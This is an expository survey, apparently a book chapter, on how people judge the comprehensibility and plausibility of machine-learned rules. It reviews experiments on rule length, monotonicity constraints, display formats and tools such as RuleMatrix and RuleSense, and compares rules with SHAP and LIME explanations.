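A rule that the temperature rises on odd-numbered days and falls on even-numbered days is easy to apply but contradicts what people know about weather. The rule that tomorrow will be about as warm as today is also easy to apply and agrees with experience, but may not satisfy someone who wants an explanation. Rules that are equally easy to apply and agree equally well with what people know can still differ in plausibility. In an earlier study of rules about which cities have a high quality of living, people gave high ratings to "many events take place" and low ratings to "at least one record made there and at least 22 companies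 or organisations".

Fürnkranz and colleagues treat each property as a prerequisite for the next. In their account, readers have to understand a rule before they can compare it with what they know, and they won't accept a rule that conflicts with that knowledge. This is too simple, because people can accept a rule they have misread.

### Medical experts and the size of rules

The learning methods described earlier mostly treat shorter rules as more interpretable. Michael Pazzani objected in 2000 that no study had shown that people find smaller models more comprehensible, or that size is the only thing that matters. Freitas (2013) compared several types of classifier and listed drawbacks of using size as the only measure.

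In *Comprehensible Knowledge-Discovery in Databases*, Pazzani, Mani and Shankle (1997) trained rule learners to screen for dementia using patients' answers to two standard cognitive tests and their age, sex and education. One resulting rule list began by classifying patients as normal if they had more than five years of education, did not know the date and did not know the name of a nearby street. The list was short and anyone could apply it, but it made little sense to a neurologist because it counted wrong answers as signs of health.

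The team solved this with monotonicity constraints. A model is monotonic in a feature if increasing that feature can only push the output in one direction. The user declares the direction for each feature. For example, more errors in recalling an address can only point towards impairment. The learner discards any condition that points the other way, so neither a single condition nor the list as a whole can treat an extra error as evidence against impairment. The table gives averages over 50 trials, each with 210 patients for training and 105 for testing.

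| | Without constraints | With constraints |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 90.6% | 90.7% |
| Conditions per list | 4.65 | 4.30 |
| Conditions that violate a constraint | 2.13 | 0 |

The two kinds of list would score almost equally on number of conditions, although nearly half the conditions in the unconstrained lists went against medical expectations. Pazzani and colleagues give two reasons why a learner selects such conditions. Like the lower tests in a tree, the later conditions in a rule are chosen using few cases, so a useless one can look informative by chance. Several conditions may also be equally informative, and the learner has no basis for choosing the one that makes sense. In an earlier experiment, Murphy and Pazzani found over 25,000 decision trees that fitted the same 20 training examples.

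In *Acceptance of Rules Generated by Machine Learning among Medical Experts*, a 2001 study posted online in 2018, experts looked at rules for dementia screening and for assessing the risk of intellectual disability, and said how willing they would be to use them in practice. On average, they were more willing to use rules learned with monotonicity constraints than rules learned without them, and the constrained rules were at least as accurate.

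Experts may even reject rules for being too short. Fürnkranz and colleagues cite a 1993 study by Kononenko in which doctors rejected a decision tree's rules for this reason. They preferred the output of a naive Bayes classifier, which showed a weight for every feature and sorted the features into those for and against the diagnosis. The two explanations differed in kind as well as length, which weakens the study as evidence about length. Allahyari and Lavesson (2011) asked 100 students to compare models on two subjects. The students found larger models more understandable for the Labor data set, whose subject the researchers expected them to know, and smaller models more understandable for contact lenses, which the researchers didn't expect them to know much about.

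A longer rule can be more useful because it describes a class instead of only identifying its members. "If it has a trunk, it is an elephant" is enough to recognise an elephant, but it omits that elephants are heavy and grey and have big ears. A company that wants to know who its customers are may prefer the fuller description.

### Length and plausibility in crowdsourced judgments

Fürnkranz and colleagues tested the link between length and plausibility directly. Across five experiments, they collected 2,958 judgments from 390 people in the United States, the United Kingdom and Canada, whom they recruited through the crowdsourcing platform CrowdFlower. In the first experiment, participants saw pairs of rules that a program had learned from data, one short and one long, and rated their preference on a five-point scale from a strong preference for one rule to a strong preference for the other.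 One pair consisted of these rules:

- IF the odour is anise, THEN the mushroom is edible.
- IF the gills are broad AND the stalk surface above the ring is smooth AND there is one ring AND the spore print is brown, THEN the mushroom is edible.

The rules in a pair covered a similar number of cases, and participants did not see how accurate the rules were. The researchers chose topics that people could understand but not reliably judge, and told participants they did not have to check whether the rules were correct. Participants therefore had to base any preference on how the rules looked to them.

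The table shows Kendall's τ, a correlation that runs from −1 to 1. A positive value means that the longer a rule was relative to its partner, the more people favoured it.

| Subject of the rules | Pairs | Judgments | τ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic accidents by country | 80 | 408 | 0.05 |
| Quality of living by city | 36 | 184 | 0.20 |
| Film ratings | 32 | 160 | −0.01 |
| Poisonous and edible mushrooms | 10 | 250 | 0.37 |

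Of the four values, only those for cities and mushrooms are statistically significant. Ignoring ties, a τ of 0.37 means that, of two judgments, the one with the greater difference in rule length also shows the stronger preference for the longer rule a little over two-thirds of the time.

The results support the claim that people do not always find shorter rules more plausible, since shorter rules had no clear advantage on any of the four subjects. They are weaker evidence that people prefer longer rules because they are longer. The largest result, for mushrooms, comes from only ten pairs of rules. The significance tests treat every judgment as independent, although many came from the same person or concerned the same pair, so they probably overstate how certain the results are. The two rules in a pair also often used different features, so someone who prefers the four conditions on gills,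 stalk, ring and spores to the single condition on smell may just trust anatomy more.

### Why a longer rule can seem better

One possible mechanism is the conjunction fallacy. Tversky and Kahneman described a woman called Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate with a history of activism, and asked whether she was more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. In their 1983 report, 85% of participants chose the second option. If B stands for "bank teller", F for "feminist" and L for the description of Linda, this cannot be right, because

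P(F and B | L) ≤ P(B | L).

Tversky and Kahneman attributed the error to representativeness, the tendency to judge probability by how well something matches a mental picture. The longer option fits the description of Linda better.

The analogy between the Linda problem and rules is loose, because the extra detail about Linda is part of what people have to estimate, while an extra condition in a rule is part of what they are given. The probability of repaying a loan can be higher for people with a high income and no missed payments than for everyone with a high income, so a reader who finds the longer rule more convincing may be correct. The reader would be wrong only in thinking that the longer rule applies to more people, since adding a condition cannot increase coverage.

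Some readers seem to make this mistake because "and" is ambiguous. "He invited friends and colleagues" does not mean that every guest was both. Someone who reads a rule this way will think that each extra condition widens it. Fürnkranz and colleagues therefore added screening questions to their second experiment. One rule in these questions had conditions that could not all be true at once, and participants had to recognise that nothing could match it. Among those who passed, the preference for longer rules disappeared for cities (τ = −0.03) and fell from 0.37 to 0.28 for mushrooms. Fürnkranz and colleagues conclude that misreading "and" explains part of the preference. But the share of people who failed the entry quiz rose from 11% to 31% for cities and from 13% to 44% for mushrooms, so the questions may have changed the result by removing careless participants, whether or not they had misread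 "and".

The third experiment concerned support, the number of cases that back up a rule. A rule's confidence is the share of matching cases for which its prediction is correct. In one pair of rules, the shorter rule predicted that English-language films get bad ratings, which was true of 518 out of 995 films, or 52%. The longer rule added the condition that the film came out in 2010, and was correct for 29 out of 55, or 53%. If the films are a random sample, the 95% confidence interval is about 49% to 55% for the first rule and 40% to 66% for the second. The extra percentage point is no reason to prefer the longer rule, and the first estimate is much more reliable.

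When participants saw these figures, their preferences followed confidence (τ = 0.24) but not support (τ = −0.08, not statistically significant). Without the figures, neither had any clear relationship with preference. This fits a known bias, insensitivity to sample size. But longer rules tend to have higher confidence and lower support, so anyone who follows confidence will often choose the rule with less support. Participants may still have given support some weight, which separate correlations can't show. The experiment also used only the film data, with 160 judgments in each group.

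Relevance had a clearer effect. Other participants rated how strongly individual conditions, such as an Academy Award nomination, influence the outcome. For cities, people preferred rules whose conditions had higher ratings, with a τ of 0.29 for the average rating in a rule and 0.31 for the highest. For mushrooms, where people rated features such as cap shape, preference correlated positively with the highest rating in a rule (0.27) but slightly negatively with the average (−0.11). One condition that seems relevant may therefore be enough to make a rule convincing. This could also explain some of the apparent preference for longer rules, which have more chances to include such a condition. There was no such effect for traffic accidents, but only six people rated the features for that subject.

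Fürnkranz and colleagues found less evidence for the recognition heuristic, the tendency to assume that a familiar thing scores higher than an unfamiliar one. For example, people may guess that Hong Kong has more inhabitants than Chongqing, which has about four times as many. The researchers estimated how familiar each condition was using PageRank, a score based on links, for the corresponding Wikipedia article. None of the correlations between this score and preference was statistically significant. PageRank is only a rough proxy for what participants recognised, so this result is weak evidence about the heuristic.

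People also seem to trust rules whose conditions belong together. In earlier work by Paulheim, they tended to accept a rule that linked quality of living to being a European capital of culture and having many book publishers. Replacing the publishers with newly founded airlines would make the rule less plausible. In 2014, Gabriel, Paulheim and Janssen steered a rule learner towards more coherent rules by measuring how closely feature names were related in WordNet, a database of word meanings, without a significant loss of accuracy.

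### Preferences between equally good solutions

In all these experiments, the two rules made different claims, so a preference could reflect beliefs about mushrooms or cities as well as the form of the rule. Pegler, Jäkel and colleagues (2026), in *Unpacking Interpretability*, removed this difficulty by using packing problems, in which a computer fits items of various sizes into bins so as to pack as much as possible. Suppose there are bins of size 10 and 6 and items of size 6, 5, 4 and 1. Both of these solutions fill every bin:

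| Solution | Bin of size 10 | Bin of size 6 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 6 and 4 | 5 and 1 |
| B | 5, 4 and 1 | 6 |

The experiment used larger problems, with four to six bins and seven to nine items. After solving seven problems themselves, participants saw pairs of optimal solutions and chose the one that was easier to understand. The team recruited 87 people online and kept 73, who gave 1,668 judgments. Before collecting the data, the team registered its hypotheses about three measures:

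- **Distance from a greedy method.** The method takes the largest bin, adds the largest item that fits, and continues until nothing else fits, then moves on to the next bin. It produces solution A. Getting from A to B means removing three assignments and adding three others, so B's distance is 6.
- **Complexity of the bins' contents.** A bin is simple if it holds few items and is nearly full or nearly empty.
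- **Disorder of the display.** This is zero if bins and items appear in order of size.

People preferred the simpler solution on all three measures. When the difference between the two solutions grew by one standard deviation, the odds of choosing the more complex one fell by 31% for visual disorder, 27% for distance from the greedy method and 21% for complexity of contents. Each effect changed the probability of choosing a given side by only six to nine percentage points. Together, the measures explained about 8% of the variation in choices. Of the 73 people, 64 were consistent on a set of linked comparisons, so their preferences were not random, and much of what they liked about the solutions remains unexplained.

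Webcams recorded where 70 of the participants looked. Pegler and colleagues expected people to spend longer looking at the more complex solution, but found no reliable relationship between gaze and any of the measures. Webcam tracking is imprecise, so they could have missed a small effect. People decided about 4% faster for each standard deviation by which the solutions differed in distance from the greedy method. The other two measures did not reliably affect speed, although both had in an exploratory study with another 73 people.

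A packing solution describes one finished arrangement, which a reader can check by adding up the items, whereas a rule makes predictions about cases nobody has seen yet. The study therefore can't show what makes a rule believable. It does show that people consistently prefer some outputs to others of equal quality, and that one thing they prefer is a result that resembles a procedure they might have used themselves. A comparable experiment on rules could show people the loan list and the order-free rules, which lead to identical decisions.

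The result on visual order probably transfers most easily, because a designer can sort the conditions within a rule without changing its meaning. Sorting the rules themselves is safe only if their order doesn't affect decisions. Pegler and colleagues acknowledge that their participants may have chosen the tidier picture rather than the one they understood better. Participants didn't have to use the solutions, so the study measures perceived understanding.

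### Distance from expert rules

Researchers don't need to ask readers whether a model agrees with existing knowledge if experts have already written that knowledge down as rules. Sirocchi, Suffian and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Machine Learning Models against Clinical Protocols for Enhanced Interpretability*, compared neural networks with a diabetes protocol made up of two rules:

- IF body mass index (BMI) is at least 30 AND blood glucose is at least 126, THEN diabetes.
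- IF BMI is at most 25 AND blood glucose is at most 100, THEN healthy.

They first extract rules from the network. They then collect every threshold in the rules and use these to cut each feature into intervals. Each rule becomes a row of ones and zeros, with a one for each interval the rule allows. If a rule has no condition on a feature, it allows all of that feature's intervals. For each patient, they compare the rows for the protocol rule and the extracted rule that apply, then average the results over all patients.

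Suppose the extracted rules are "IF glucose is at least 140, THEN diabetes" and "IF glucose is below 140, THEN healthy". For a patient with a BMI of 35 and glucose of 150, the comparison is:

| | BMI under 25 | BMI 25–30 | BMI over 30 | Glucose under 100 | Glucose 100–126 | Glucose 126–140 | Glucose over 140 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protocol | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Extracted rule | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

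The rows match in four of seven places, so their similarity is 4/7, or 0.57, and their distance is 1 − 0.57 = 0.43. Most of the distance is there because the extracted rule doesn't use BMI. Sirocchi and colleagues also tried the Jaccard index, which leaves out places where both rows have a zero and gives a similarity of 2/5 here. They favour counting all matches, because a value that both rules exclude is as informative as one that both allow.

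The team tested the measure on the records of 768 women. One network learned from the data alone. In training the other, the team gave patients whom the protocol classifies correctly two and a half times as much weight as the rest. The two networks had almost the same accuracy, 76.2% and 76.5%. Relative accuracy, the share of the protocol's correct classifications that the model also gets right, was 90% for the first network and 97% for the second. The second network's extracted rules were also closer to the protocol, whether the team extracted two rules or twelve. Since the training rewarded agreement with the protocol, this result shows that the measures can detect such agreement, but not that agreement makes a model better for patients.

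The distance compares only the rules' conditions, so a rule with the protocol's exact conditions but the opposite diagnosis would have a distance of zero. Sirocchi and colleagues partly address this by repeating the comparison on patients whom the protocol and both networks classify correctly, and the second network's rules are still closer. The score also depends on which other rule sets are in the comparison. If a third set had thresholds at 160 and 180, the last glucose interval would split into three. The two rows above would then match in six of nine places, and their similarity would rise to 0.67 although neither rule had changed. The distance also leaves out patients for whom the protocol gives no answer, such as one with a BMI of 35 and glucose of 110.

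### Plausible but false rules

A rule can be convincing but wrong. The crowdsourced experiments can't detect this because they used topics on which participants could not reliably tell true rules from false ones. Their plausibility scores measure how appealing a rule is and contain little or no information about whether it is true.

The problem is worse for surrogates, because a rule can be sensible about the world but false about the model. For example, the loan surrogate's explanation was a lack of savings, when the network was using short employment. Both reasons sound sensible, so a plausibility rating would not reveal that the surrogate's is false. Monotonicity constraints could even hide a fault in the model. If a black box treated not knowing the date as a sign of health, a doctor would need to find out, but a surrogate with Pazzani's constraints could not express it. The constraints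 suit a model that people will use directly, but are risky in a surrogate meant to explain another model.

Plausibility scores are still useful for predicting whether people will adopt a model. An accurate screening rule does not help patients if doctors refuse to use it. The scores can also help people choose between models that predict equally well, since picking the more acceptable one does not reduce measured accuracy.

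Low scores can show which rules to investigate. An implausible condition may come from a chance pattern, a misdiagnosed patient or a recording error, but it may also be a discovery. Pazzani and colleagues write that they would tolerate violations if accuracy required them, and that explaining such violations might lead to new insights. They also tested the effect of incorrect knowledge by reversing every constraint so that, for example, old age counted against dementia. Accuracy fell significantly, but only from 90.6% to 88.1%. A team that looked only at the accuracy of its constrained model could easily miss a mistaken expert belief, so it should also train a model without the constraints and compare the two.

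## The same rules shown as text, tables, trees and graphics

To isolate the effect of a display, researchers keep the rules fixed and change only how people see them. Suppose one group of loan officers answers questions about the three loan rules from sentences, and another answers the same questions from this grid:

| Rule | Income | Missed payments | Employment | Savings | Debt | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
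| R1 | high | none | | | | approve |
| R2 | | | long | yes | low | approve |
| R3 | | two or more | | | | reject |

If participants are randomly assigned to groups, any difference in results beyond random variation comes from the display. Someone looking for every rule about missed payments can read down one column of the grid, whereas in the sentences that condition comes second in R1 and first in R3. The grid takes up more space because nine of its 15 condition cells are empty.

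The grid contains exactly the same rules as the sentences, but a decision table usually doesn't. The loan list's table, for instance, has five rows and no column for income. An experiment that compares a list with a decision table may therefore be testing a change in content as well as display.

These experiments often record confidence as well as speed, accuracy and perceived effort. Confidence should be compared with accuracy, because a display that makes people more confident but no more accurate could do harm. Many experiments show each person only one display, because someone who has already answered a question from the text may remember the answer when they see the grid. These experiments need more participants to even out differences in reading speed between groups.

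### Tables, trees and text

Huysmans, Dejaeger and colleagues (2011) compared decision tables, binary decision trees, ordinary IF–THEN rules, and "oblique" rules, whose conditions combine several features, in *An empirical evaluation of the comprehensibility of decision table, tree and rule*. Inexperienced users solved problems significantly more accurately, quickly and confidently with tables than with the other formats. In a vote afterwards, they also clearly preferred tables for ease of use.

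Alignment probably explains part of this result. *RuleMatrix* credits Huysmans and colleagues with observing that features appear in a different place in each textual rule, so readers waste time matching the features of a case to those in the text. The comparison with oblique rules reveals less about display, because a condition that combines several features takes more work to understand in any format.

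Other studies ranked the forms differently. According to Yuan and colleagues, Vessey and Weber (1986) found that structured text worked better than trees or tables when people had to identify the conditions for a particular action. Subramanian and colleagues (1992) asked people to simulate investment strategies and found that trees worked better than a hierarchical table.

*The comprehension of knowledge bases as a factor of effectiveness* reports an experiment with DEX, a program for building decision-support systems, in which trees also had a marked advantage. The experiment compared trees with tables of rules, three-dimensional graphs and regression weights, and participants rated trees the most comprehensible way of showing DEX's rules. Regression weights give one number per criterion, much as charts of feature contributions do, and leave out how the criteria combine, so that part of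 the comparison did not keep the logic fixed. In Allahyari and Lavesson's study, students also found trees easier to understand than rules, but the models came from different learning algorithms, so the students were judging different content as well as different forms.

The choice of task can explain some of the disagreement. A reader of the loan tree simulates a decision by answering one question at a time until they reach an end point, usually after a single question, so the tree format suits a task like simulating an investment strategy. A reader who wants to find out what leads to rejection has to find three end points and trace each path back to the top. Structured text keeps each action next to its conditions, which may be why it did well in Vessey and Weber's task.

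Format can also affect how well people write rules. Halverson (1993), in *An empirical investigation comparing IF-THEN rules and decision tables*, studied 30 undergraduates over eight weeks as they programmed rule-based expert systems. After four weeks, their decision tables covered cases significantly more consistently than their IF–THEN rules. The loan features show why a table might help. Missed payments have three possible values (none, one, and two or more) and the other four features have two each, so there are 3 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 48 combinations. Someone filling in a table can see which combinations still have no decision, which is harder to see in a list of rules.

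The task can't explain all the differences in results, because Huysmans and colleagues found tables better across a whole set of problems. The studies also differed in their participants, their rules and the quality of each display. Tables can be laid out in many ways, and unnecessary branches would put a tree at a disadvantage, since Piltaver and colleagues found that people take longer to reach answers deeper in a tree. A direct test would present the same rules in every form for every task and check whether the best form changes with the task.

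### Lining up the features

Yuan and colleagues tested several displays on two tasks, though all their displays were lists or grids of rules. They began by identifying four choices that a designer has to make: whether to line up the features in columns, how to order the features, how to order the rules, and whether to express conditions in symbols or graphics. Their experiment varied the first and last of these in four displays:

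- a plain text list, which served as the baseline
- text in aligned columns
- graphics in aligned columns, where the position and colour of small cells show which values satisfy a condition
- text and graphics together in aligned columns.

Every participant saw the same 18 rules, which predicted a high or low risk of a disease. The rules used eight features, each with values such as low, medium and high, and no rule had more than three conditions. An algorithm had learned them from real diabetes data. In a pilot study, participants could predict the answers from what they already knew about factors such as age and body mass index, and paid little attention to the display. The team therefore renamed the features after minerals, such as magnesium and calcium, and replaced diabetes with an invented disease.

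In the first task, participants reasoned from conditions to outcomes. A typical question was to find the most common prediction among the rules that match a person with high calcium. In the second task, they reasoned from outcomes to conditions, for instance to find the most common magnesium value among the rules that predict high risk. Harder questions involved a second feature or a range of values.

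The team recruited 338 people from the United States and the United Kingdom through Prolific, an online platform. Each person watched a four-minute tutorial, passed a quiz and practised on a smaller set of rules about credit risk. They then answered six questions for each task, each with three options. The first question of each type was a warm-up and did not count. The team had registered its hypotheses and analysis in advance, including limits for excluding people who answered too fast (under 5 seconds per question) or too slowly (over 100 seconds in the first task or 120 in the second). The final analysis covered 303 people, with 73 to 78 for each display.

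The table shows how each aligned display differed from the plain list.

| Measure | Text in columns | Graphics in columns | Text and graphics in columns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response time, first task | −18.4 s | −19.4 s | −18.6 s |
| Response time, second task | −7.4 s | −11.5 s | −9.9 s |
| Accuracy, first task | +3 points | +2 points | +2 points |
| Accuracy, second task | 0 points | −2 points | +1 point |
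| Confidence (1 to 5), first task | +0.25 | +0.21 | +0.18 |
| Confidence (1 to 5), second task | +0.12 | +0.05 | −0.08 |

With the plain list, people took just over 40 seconds per question in the first task, and aligned columns saved nearly half that time. In the second task, people took around 40 seconds with the list, and aligned columns saved between a fifth and a little over a quarter of that. The same people used the same rules and displays in both tasks, so this is good evidence that how much a display helps depends on the question.

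The difference makes sense if we break the tasks into steps, as Yuan and colleagues did before running the experiment. The first task starts with finding every rule that mentions calcium, which columns make much easier. The second starts with finding the rules that predict high risk, which all four displays already listed first, so columns could only help with the later steps.

Graphics had a smaller effect than alignment. In the first task, people were only one second faster with graphics than with text in columns. In the second task, they were four seconds faster, which is over a third of the total time saved. Combining text and graphics was not the fastest option, contrary to what Yuan and colleagues had expected. They suggest that people may have spent extra time reading the text. The experiment did not include graphics without columns, so it can't show whether graphics would help in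 an ordinary list.

They had also expected people to be most confident with the plain list because it was the most familiar, but in the first task people were slightly more confident with all three aligned displays.

Average effort ratings were 0.03 to 0.27 points lower for the aligned displays than for the list, which Yuan and colleagues take to mean that the aligned displays required less effort. But a shorter account of the experiment, *An Exploration And Validation of Visual Factors in Understanding Classification Rule Sets* (Yuan, Nov and Bertini, 2021), defines 1 as high effort and 5 as low effort, so lower ratings would mean more effort. Either the definition or the interpretation must be wrong, although the differences are too small for the error to matter much.

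The questions also limit what we can conclude from the time savings, because people had to count rules rather than apply the model. For example, if two rules that match a person with high calcium predict low risk and a third predicts high risk, the correct answer is "low risk", even if the third rule covers most of the patients. The experiment therefore shows that columns help people search and compare rules. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't test whether people understand the model better.

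Renaming the features also limits how far the results apply. It prevents people from guessing, but also from noticing anything odd. A doctor who saw a rule linking lower body mass index to diabetes might stop to investigate, but would have no reason to question a rule linking magnesium to an imaginary disease.

Yuan and colleagues recommend aligned columns with graphics, with or without text, but warn that these displays take up more room. With 18 rules and eight features, the grid has 144 cells. At three conditions per rule, at most 54 cells are filled and at least 90 are blank. The blank cells can also separate conditions in the same rule, which makes a single rule harder to read.

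### When nearly everyone answers correctly

Accuracy in the first task was close to 100% with every display, so no display could have improved it much. Yuan and colleagues had expected this, because they designed the tasks to measure speed more than correctness. High accuracy makes the response times easier to trust, because people can't have saved much time by guessing.

It is much weaker evidence that the displays lead to equally few mistakes. If people got 95% of answers right with the plain list and 98% with text in columns, the difference would be only three percentage points, but the columns would have eliminated 60% of the errors. With groups of 73 and 78 people answering five questions each, the margin of error for that difference would be about 2.6 points either way if the answers were independent. It would be wider in practice, because someone who misunderstands one question is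 more likely to misunderstand the next. An experiment of this size can therefore hardly distinguish a display that prevents most mistakes from one that prevents none.

Harder questions, longer rule sets or time limits would leave more room for differences in accuracy. Time limits lowered accuracy in the pilot studies by Lage and colleagues. With a 30-second limit on the first task, many readers of the plain list would probably not have answered in time, and the difference in speed would have become a difference in accuracy.

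### Tools for longer rule lists

Yuan and colleagues consider lists of more than about ten rules surprisingly daunting. Designers have responded with interactive tools that add filters and summaries to the basic grid.

*RuleMatrix* is for experts in fields such as medicine who know little about machine learning. It trains a rule list as a surrogate for a black box and displays the list in three parts:

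- **The matrix** has a row for each rule and a column for each feature. A cell with a condition contains a small chart of the feature's values in the data, with a shaded box over the range that the rule accepts.
- **The data flow** is a stream that runs down the left side. At each rule, a branch leaves the stream, and its width shows how many cases the rule decides.
- **The support view** gives each rule's fidelity to the black box. It also shows the black box's predictions for the cases the rule decides, with stripes marking the wrong ones.

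Unlike a plain grid, the data flow shows readers that the rules apply in order. For the loan list, it would show that 60 of the 100 applicants continue past R1 and 35 continue past R2.

The support view could give false reassurance because its colours aren't adjusted for the baseline. It colours fidelity green above 80%, yellow from 50% to 80%, and red below 50%. Since the lender's network approves 80% of applicants, a rule that approved people by their month of birth would have a fidelity of about 80%, which is the threshold for green. Starting the colour scale at each class's baseline would avoid this.

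Users can collapse rules that cover few cases or have low confidence into a single expandable row. *RuleMatrix* claims that people can explore over 100 rules this way without a major cognitive burden. The tool needs these filters because, in tests on three data sets, training the surrogate on more generated cases generally raised its fidelity but also made the rule list much longer. Across seven data sets, the average fidelity of the lists to neural networks ranged from 87% to 98%. These figures do not measure whether the display helps anyone understand the rules.

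A grid with one row per rule is impractical for thousands of rules. *Interactive Visual Exploration of Rule-Based Model Logic* (Andrienko, Andrienko and Kathirgamanathan, 2026) presents RuleSense, a method for checking whether the logic of a model with this many rules agrees with expert knowledge. One example is a random forest that recognises whether a fishing vessel is moving forward, trawling, entering or leaving port, or anchoring. It has 100 trees and an accuracy of 99.33% on 4,798 test cases. Converting its paths into rules and removing duplicates leaves 9,939 rules.

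RuleSense summarises these rules in heatmaps. For each class and feature, it divides the feature's range into intervals and colours each interval according to how many rules include it. Bars beside the heatmap show the share of rules for that class that use the feature. The analyst can filter the rules by class, feature or range of values and inspect the remaining ones individually. For anchoring, the rules mostly involve very low speeds and a small maximum distance from port, as an expert would expect.

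The same heatmap uses a logarithmic scale, which makes another part of it seem to contradict this. The left half of the scale represents negative logarithms, or distances of less than one unit, so the anchoring rules appear to favour medium to high values of the minimum distance from port. Someone who overlooked the scale would wrongly suspect a fault in the model. Readers can misread graphics as easily as sentences, and a test that covers only the rules would not detect such misreadings.

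Like the coherence coefficient, the heatmaps count rules instead of the cases they cover. Andrienko and colleagues argue that counting cases could hide an implausible rule that rarely applies but matters for safety. Counting rules also lets the tool work without any data. But a dark patch on the heatmap may have little to do with how the model treats most vessels.

RuleSense also uses computation to find faults. It looks for pairs of rules that give different predictions although one rule's conditions are strictly more general than the other's, as with these two:

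- IF speed is low, THEN anchoring.
- IF speed is low AND the path has many turns, THEN trawling.

In the vessel model, the program found 113 rules involved in such contradictions, and removing them did not affect accuracy. It then removed 311 rules that were redundant because a more general rule made the same prediction. Accuracy rose to 99.35%, a negligible gain of about one more correct case in the test set. The result mainly shows that these 424 rules contributed little to the forest's decisions. Contradictions are normal in a random forest because the trees vote, so a contradictory rule doesn't necessarily make the model's final output wrong.

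To see which conditions tend to occur together, Andrienko and colleagues use topic modelling, a technique for finding themes in collections of texts. They group similar numerical thresholds, then treat each rule as a document and each condition as a word. A "topic" is a combination of conditions that recurs across many rules, such as low speed and a winding path, though few individual rules may contain the whole combination. Topics give a useful overview, but an analyst who treats one as a rule may be describing logic that the model never applies in that form.

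### Case studies, user studies and experiments

Yuan and colleagues wrote in 2021 that they knew of no controlled experiment on *RuleMatrix* or two similar tools. *RuleMatrix* instead relied on two use cases and a usability study. For RuleSense, Andrienko and colleagues carried out two case studies themselves, one on the vessels and one on a model that predicts the course of COVID-19. They then asked four machine-learning experts and an epidemiologist to evaluate the method. These methods of evaluation are suited to different questions from a controlled experiment.

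A case study can show that a tool works on a real model and that someone can learn from it, but not that they needed the tool to do so. The 113 contradictory rules, for example, came from a program that compares conditions, and the program could have printed them as plain text. Developers also know their own tool unusually well and can choose which examples to publish. A usage scenario is weaker still if it only describes how an imaginary user might work, because it doesn't show that a real person could follow the same steps.

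Small user studies are good at finding problems. If a feature of the display confuses 30% of users, the chance that it will confuse at least one of four participants is 1 − 0.7⁴, or 76%. During the development of *RuleMatrix*, two graduate students found an early version of the error display "confusing" and "distracting". The team chose a simpler one, although it no longer showed the true class of misclassified cases.

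Samples this small provide little evidence of success. Even if all four participants completed a task, the 95% confidence interval for the success rate among similar users would run from about 40% to 100%. Without a comparison group, we also couldn't tell whether they would have done just as well with a spreadsheet.

The epidemiologist who evaluated RuleSense had knowledge of the subject that online participants lack. Andrienko and colleagues report that the expert found strong agreement between the COVID-19 model's rules and known patterns of the disease, as well as some structural limitations of the model. This suggests that the tool can support an informed discussion, but the evidence is one person's judgement of how plausible the rules are.

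A controlled experiment can show that a display causes an improvement, but it usually tests only a small part of a tool. The experiment by Yuan and colleagues supports the aligned columns in *RuleMatrix*. It did not test the data flow or the fidelity colours, and it provides little evidence about heatmaps that combine thousands of rules. Its participants answered short questions about 18 rules on a static display, whereas someone auditing the vessel model might spend hours filtering 9,939 rules.

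Researchers could bring the two approaches closer together by planting faults in a model, much as Zhong and colleagues planted rules in theirs. They might reverse a few conditions so that, for example, high speed counts as evidence of anchoring. One randomly chosen group of analysts would look for the faults with RuleSense, and another would use a sortable, filterable spreadsheet of the same rules. The researchers would then count how many planted faults each group found, how many sound rules it wrongly flagged and how long it took. A spreadsheet is a better comparison than a text file because its columns are already aligned. Against plain text, RuleSense could do better simply because it lines up the features.

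## Charts of feature contributions compared with rules

A feature contribution is a number that measures how far one feature pushed a prediction up or down. Charts of these numbers are the main alternative to rules for explaining a single decision. Comparing them with rules is harder than comparing two layouts of the same rules, because a chart and a rule contain different information. A test can therefore favour one of them if its questions require information that only that form shows.

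### Four explanations of one rejection

Suppose a network gives each applicant a score from three features, and the lender rejects anyone who scores below 50%. In this table, low debt adds 5 points to the score and high debt subtracts 5.

| | Savings | No savings |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than two missed payments | 90% | 80% |
| Two or more missed payments | 70% | 30% |

A fifth of applicants have two or more missed payments, half have savings and half have low debt, and the three features are independent. One applicant has two missed payments, no savings and low debt. Their score is 30 + 5 = 35%, so the lender rejects them.

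A SHAP waterfall chart starts from a base value, which here is the average score of 78%, and adds a bar for each feature until it reaches the applicant's score:

score = base value + φ₁ + φ₂ + φ₃.

Each φ is a Shapley value, an idea from game theory. To calculate it, the method fixes the features at the applicant's values one at a time, records how the average score changes, and averages each feature's changes over every possible order. If missed payments are fixed first, the average falls from 78% to 50%, and fixing savings then lowers it to 30%. In the opposite order, fixing savings lowers it from 78% to 70%, and fixing missed payments lowers it from 70% to 30%. Missed payments therefore contribute −34 points, the average of −28 and −40, and the lack of savings contributes −14. Low debt contributes +5 in any order. Added to the starting average, the three contributions give the applicant's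 score: 78 − 34 − 14 + 5 = 35.

LIME fits a linear formula as a local surrogate and charts its weights as bars pointing left or right, next to the model's probability for each outcome. If LIME used only the three variations on the applicant's case that each change a single feature, the weights would be −50 for missed payments, −40 for no savings and +10 for low debt. LIME normally uses many more variations, so its weights would differ.

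Ceteris-paribus profiles plot each feature separately, showing what the score would be if only that feature changed. The applicant would score 85% with fewer missed payments, 75% with savings and 25% with high debt. The plots don't show each feature's contribution, so readers have to judge a feature's importance by how much the score varies across its plot.

Anchors gives the rule "IF two or more missed payments AND no savings, THEN reject". It also gives the rule's precision, the share of matching cases for which the model makes the same prediction. Here precision is 100%, because nobody who matches the rule can score above 35%.

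| Question | SHAP waterfall | LIME | Ceteris-paribus | Anchors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which feature counted most? | missed payments | missed payments | readers estimate it | not shown |
| Would savings reverse the decision? | not shown | probably | yes | not shown |
| Would the applicant still fail with high debt? | not shown | probably | yes | yes |

Readers can easily get the second question wrong with a SHAP chart. They might remove the −14 for savings, get 49%, and conclude that the applicant would still narrowly fail, but the true score would be 75%. The chart divides up the difference between this applicant's score and the average score, and doesn't predict what would happen if one feature changed.

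### Six displays of a biased loan model

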